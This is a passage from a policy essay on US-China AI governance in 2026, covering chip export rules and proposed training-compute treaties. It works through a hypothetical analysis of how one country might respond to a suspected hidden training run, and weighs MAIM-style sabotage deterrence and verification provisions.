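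The rule may also improve the evidence for future accusations. BIS expects exporters to obtain records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns those customers. Until now, a foreign data centre operator could truthfully say it didn't know whom a customer was working for. But the rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought existing law didn't give it that power.

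Within days, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. This was the clearest effect on either accused company, and the timing makes the rule the likely reason. The deal shows that Moonshot was ready to pay for Blackwells abroad, but a plan to rent chips in November is not evidence of what it had used in July.

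The rule is much harder to attribute to the July accusations. A connection is plausible because Bessent was one of the accusers, and BIS said that his department and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. Thailand, which Kratsios had named, is also among the five countries with new licence requirements. But officials and legislators had been discussing remote access for years, and a larger scandal broke just before the rule appeared. Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid reports about an alleged Chinese spy linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under American investigation since 2024 over whether it had diverted chips to China. Beijing called the spying allegations groundless. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) places the rule in the context of worldwide attention to chip diversion and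 the prospect of close scrutiny by Congress.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, among them Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The scandal explains this step better than the charges against Moonshot do, since neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek was on the list of seven published in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The department chose its words more carefully than Kratsios had, citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or might become involved in diverting chips, without saying that any of them had done so. Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Even if that is true, it does not contradict a finding about risk, so Apex could still have trouble getting off the list.

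## Handling a suspected hidden training run under an AI agreement

The November chip rule restricts what Chinese companies can do with American chips. It does not cover models China trains on Huawei's chips or training that American companies do at home. Only an agreement between the two governments could limit both, and so far they have agreed on very little.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

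On 20 September 2026, Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls, so it probably would not have covered the charges against DeepSeek and Moonshot.

After that week's summit, each government published its own version of the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they differ mainly in the name, which is "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the White House version and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese State Council's. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents. The American fact sheet does not define an incident, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). A government that suspected a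 hidden training run could send a question through the channel, but the published wording does not oblige the other side to answer. Kratsios, who had accused Moonshot in July, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Bessent gave more detail on the plans in New York on 10 November, saying he expected the two countries to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing methods would show each country how the other tests models, but would not let it test the other country's models itself.

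Bessent reported an understanding on military decisions after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November, but VOA noted that it appears in no written statement. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The understanding also covers only the use of AI, so an army could secretly train a model of any size without violating it.

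On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no content or timetable for them. The two governments have announced nothing that limits training or lets either check the other. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), American companies agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December, but the agreement gives Beijing no access.

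### Two proposals for limiting training

The strictest detailed proposal is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. It would make three things breaches:

- a training run above 10^24 FLOP
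- a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP without approval and monitoring
- more than 16 H100-equivalents kept together outside a monitored site

These limits are low. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the hypothetical run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be 500 times the limit of 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they could do 10^22 FLOP in 18 days but would need about five years to do 10^24.

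Under such a treaty, an accuser would not have to prove that a training run had a military purpose, because its size alone would make it a breach. For an unmonitored building, the accuser would only have to show that the chips were there. Proving a breach at a monitored site would be harder, because inspectors would still have to distinguish training from serving users.

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by Anthony Aguirre, proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA. The "custodians" of AI hardware would report how much computing they did, and the hardware would also send usage data directly to the agency. A mismatch between the two would be good evidence of a false report. The agency and its member states would agree on computing limits with legal force in each country, and exceeding a limit would be a breach.

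No government has adopted either proposal, and the draft treaty itself acknowledges that the political will is missing.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose two countries, A and B, have agreed to limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP but have not agreed to inspections. A's intelligence agency applies the screening test described earlier to 106 data centres in B. The test flags about six, each with a 13% chance of being the violator.

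The agency then receives two reports about one of the six. The first is that its owner has bought chips through a chain of small intermediaries, which A's analysts think is four times as likely at a violator as at an innocent site. The second, with a likelihood ratio of 3, is that several prominent AI researchers have moved to the nearest town.

| What A has | Odds of a breach | Probability |
|---|---|---|
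| The flag alone | 0.15 to 1 | 13% |
| The flag and two reports from one informant | 0.15 × 4 = 0.61 to 1 | 38% |
| The flag and two independent reports | 0.15 × 4 × 3 = 1.83 to 1 | 65% |

The middle row counts the two reports as one, at the higher ratio. All three figures also assume that exactly one site in B is breaking the limit. If A thinks it equally likely that there is one violator or none, the figures drop to about 7%, 23% and 48%.

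A could ask B privately what the site is for. It could propose a joint technical review, in which engineers from both countries examine electricity records, customers' bills and chip counts. It could accuse B in public, or take countermeasures such as cutting off chip supplies or resuming its own large training runs. Each response brings some gain if the run is real and some cost if it isn't:

value = probability × gain − (1 − probability) × cost

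The gains and costs below are invented, in arbitrary units, and doing nothing counts as zero.

| Response | Gain if the run is real | Cost if the site is innocent | Value at 13% | Value at 38% | Value at 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Joint review | 25 | 5 | −1.1 | 6.4 | 14.5 |
| Public charge | 30 | 30 | −22 | −7 | 9 |
| Countermeasures | 40 | 80 | −64 | −34 | −2 |

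At a 13% probability of a hidden run, the private query is the only step worth taking. A can ask about all six flagged sites at once so that B does not learn which one worries A. A review would damage the two countries' goodwill too much for a suspicion this weak, a public charge would very probably be false, and countermeasures would be reckless.

When the probability of a breach reaches 38%, the joint review becomes the best choice, and B's answer to the query matters more. Suppose an innocent B would hand over the site's customer records 60% of the time and a guilty B 20% of the time. If B hands them over, the probability of a breach falls from 38% to 17%. If B refuses, it rises to 55%. A should still keep the matter private. At 38%, countermeasures would punish an innocent country more often than a guilty one.

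At 65% confidence, a public charge is better than silence, but a review is better than either. A should therefore go public only if B refuses the review or keeps delaying it, and should call the matter a "concern", since about one such charge in three would be false. If A needs to apply pressure, it could pause new chip licences, which it can restore if the suspicion proves wrong. Resuming its own large training runs would be much harder to reverse.

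A public charge is a bad idea if the two reports share an informant, because the probability of a hidden training run is then only 38%, but it is reasonable if they don't, because the probability rises to 65%. A's agency should find out which is true before anyone speaks to B.

After a false charge, the accused company could lose foreign customers, and B could become less willing to answer the next query. Other countries might also conclude that the agreement was failing and start training again. If A misses a real run, it keeps observing a limit that B ignores, and B gains a model that A does not know exists. A government that feared missing a real run more might double every gain in the table. A public charge would then be worth making at 38% and countermeasures at 65%, although the review would still be better than either.

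### Where nuclear experience is a poor guide

Soviet builders worked on the Krasnoyarsk radar for years without finishing it, and Moscow agreed to demolish it more than five years after Reagan's charge. But B's run lasts only 90 days. If B took 30 days to answer the query and the review took another 60, the run would be over before the engineers reported.

B's government might also not know whether the training run took place. Private companies train most large AI models, whereas governments ran the secret nuclear programmes described earlier. B could sincerely deny a run that one of its companies was hiding from it. An agreement would have to make each government responsible for finding out what happens on its own territory.

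A violation found late is also harder to undo, so finding the run in its first month is worth far more than proving it a year later. Moscow could pull down a radar, and South Africa could dismantle six bombs, but a trained model is a set of files. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. B could delete the weights in front of witnesses, but nobody could confirm that it had kept no copy.

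The data centre may be doing ordinary work. If A disabled it by mistake, hospitals and banks that rent computing there could lose services they depend on. An attack on a secret centrifuge hall can also kill people and spread contamination, but it is less likely to disrupt such services.

Finally, A and B would have to keep lowering their limit. The draft treaty cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, three years from now a run of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP could match what takes 10^24 today. A single invention can cause a faster drop. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress. Under an outdated limit, B might comply and still produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent, which would leave A with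 a serious security problem but no breach to allege.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Some strategists think states will restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals' survival whether it controlled the system or lost control of it. They conclude that rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and that a government that expected this would not start one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

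The possible attacks form a ladder:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the weights or the training process.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centre.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower rungs of the escalation ladder would usually be enough. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a developer might never learn that somebody had interfered. They doubt that a country could protect itself by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and insiders could still betray the project.

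This kind of deterrence needs very good detection. The attacker must find the project, judge how far it has progressed and distinguish it from a commercial service, all before training ends. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. That may well be true, but an army hiding a training run could bar its staff from using either.

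Iklé's comparison of gains and penalties shows the difficulty. If sabotage also takes away the cheater's gain, cheating pays as long as:

(1 − p) × G > p × C

Here G is what the run is worth, p is the chance that a rival finds it in time, and C is the further damage the cheater suffers if that happens. If the chance of discovery is 5% each month, as assumed earlier, p is 14% for a 90-day run in an existing building, and C must be about six times G to deter the run. For a two-year project that includes building the data centre, p is 71% and C need only be 0.4 times G. The threat is much more convincing against a giant new complex in the desert, the sort of project Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have in mind, than against a hidden run on existing chips.

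Critics of MAIM mostly attack the nuclear comparison. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, based on an intelligence judgement about a project whose danger nobody can measure. Two nuclear powers might also hesitate to bomb each other's data centres, which would make the threat to do so hard to believe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the arrangement a possible default but is less confident about it, saying that the consequences of breaking the norms are "hopefully" large enough to prevent anyone from doing so.

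Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They list setting escalation thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the problems without a tidy solution. They also say that a country can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so it need not rely on spies alone or attack data centres that only serve consumers. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it makes the scheme depend on access that the rival has to grant. The draft treaty also allows its members to disrupt a forbidden project if sanctions fail, but they would have agreed beforehand on what was forbidden.

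If A were already threatening sabotage, a public accusation might calm matters by giving B a last chance to open the site and other governments time to mediate. But it would also commit A's leaders in front of their own voters, and they might feel obliged to act if B refused. B would learn that an attack could be close. With 60 days of training left, it would have good reason to hurry, copy its unfinished weights to other sites and prepare to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rumours alone could set off such fears.

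An accusation therefore seems more likely to hasten escalation unless A offers a way out, such as promising not to attack before a fixed date if B agrees to allow a visit by then. A might also never make the accusation if it planned to damage the run secretly, because naming the site would make it the obvious suspect. At 65% confidence, about a third of such attacks would hit an innocent data centre, and B might never get a chance to answer the accusation.

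### Provisions that would make charges checkable

The simplest provision would require each country to declare every site with more than an agreed number of chips, and would make keeping a large undeclared site a breach in itself. If half of violators and 2% of innocent operators failed to declare a site, being undeclared would have a likelihood ratio of 25, compared with 16 for failing the screening test. A site that was undeclared and also failed the test would have a 79% chance of being the violator, if the two kinds of evidence were independent. Declarations alone would not be enough, because a country could run a forbidden computation at a declared site. Under the draft treaty, each side is also expected to assume that the other is hiding chips.

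Shared sensors would help with declared sites. Meters could send each building's electricity use to both governments every hour, and Aguirre's self-reporting hardware would record the computing itself. In a proposal they call speculative, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a project and report only whether it kept to its limits, which would protect the developer's secrets. The agreement would also have to specify what happens when a sensor stops transmitting, as China's test-ban stations did for about a year.

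A and B would need a channel for queries. They could set up a body that meets in private, like the old American-Soviet commission, but with permanent technical staff and deadlines measured in days. It should be able to discuss how a company got its chips, which Bessent's September proposal left out.

The two governments could also agree in advance on what each grade of finding requires and what it permits:

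| Grade | Evidence required | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | One unexplained sign | The host country answers within 14 days |
| Concern | Two independent sources, or no adequate answer | A joint review reports within another 14 days |
| Breach | Confirmation by the review or the shared sensors | Countermeasures become lawful |

In the hypothetical case, two reports from one informant would leave the matter an open question, while two independent reports would make it a concern. Neither would allow countermeasures. If A asked its question on the first day of the run, the reviewers would report by day 28, with about two months of training left. B could refuse the review, but it would then be breaking a promise, and A could say so publicly without revealing how it found the site.

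Grades like these are useless until there is a limit to breach. The two governments could exchange lists of sites before then, and under the draft treaty, transparency measures would come first. A bilateral exchange would not need the global agency that Kratsios objects to. But Beijing would have to reveal more new information than Washington, because satellite images and local permits have already made many of the large American sites public. China would probably want something in return, most obviously chips.
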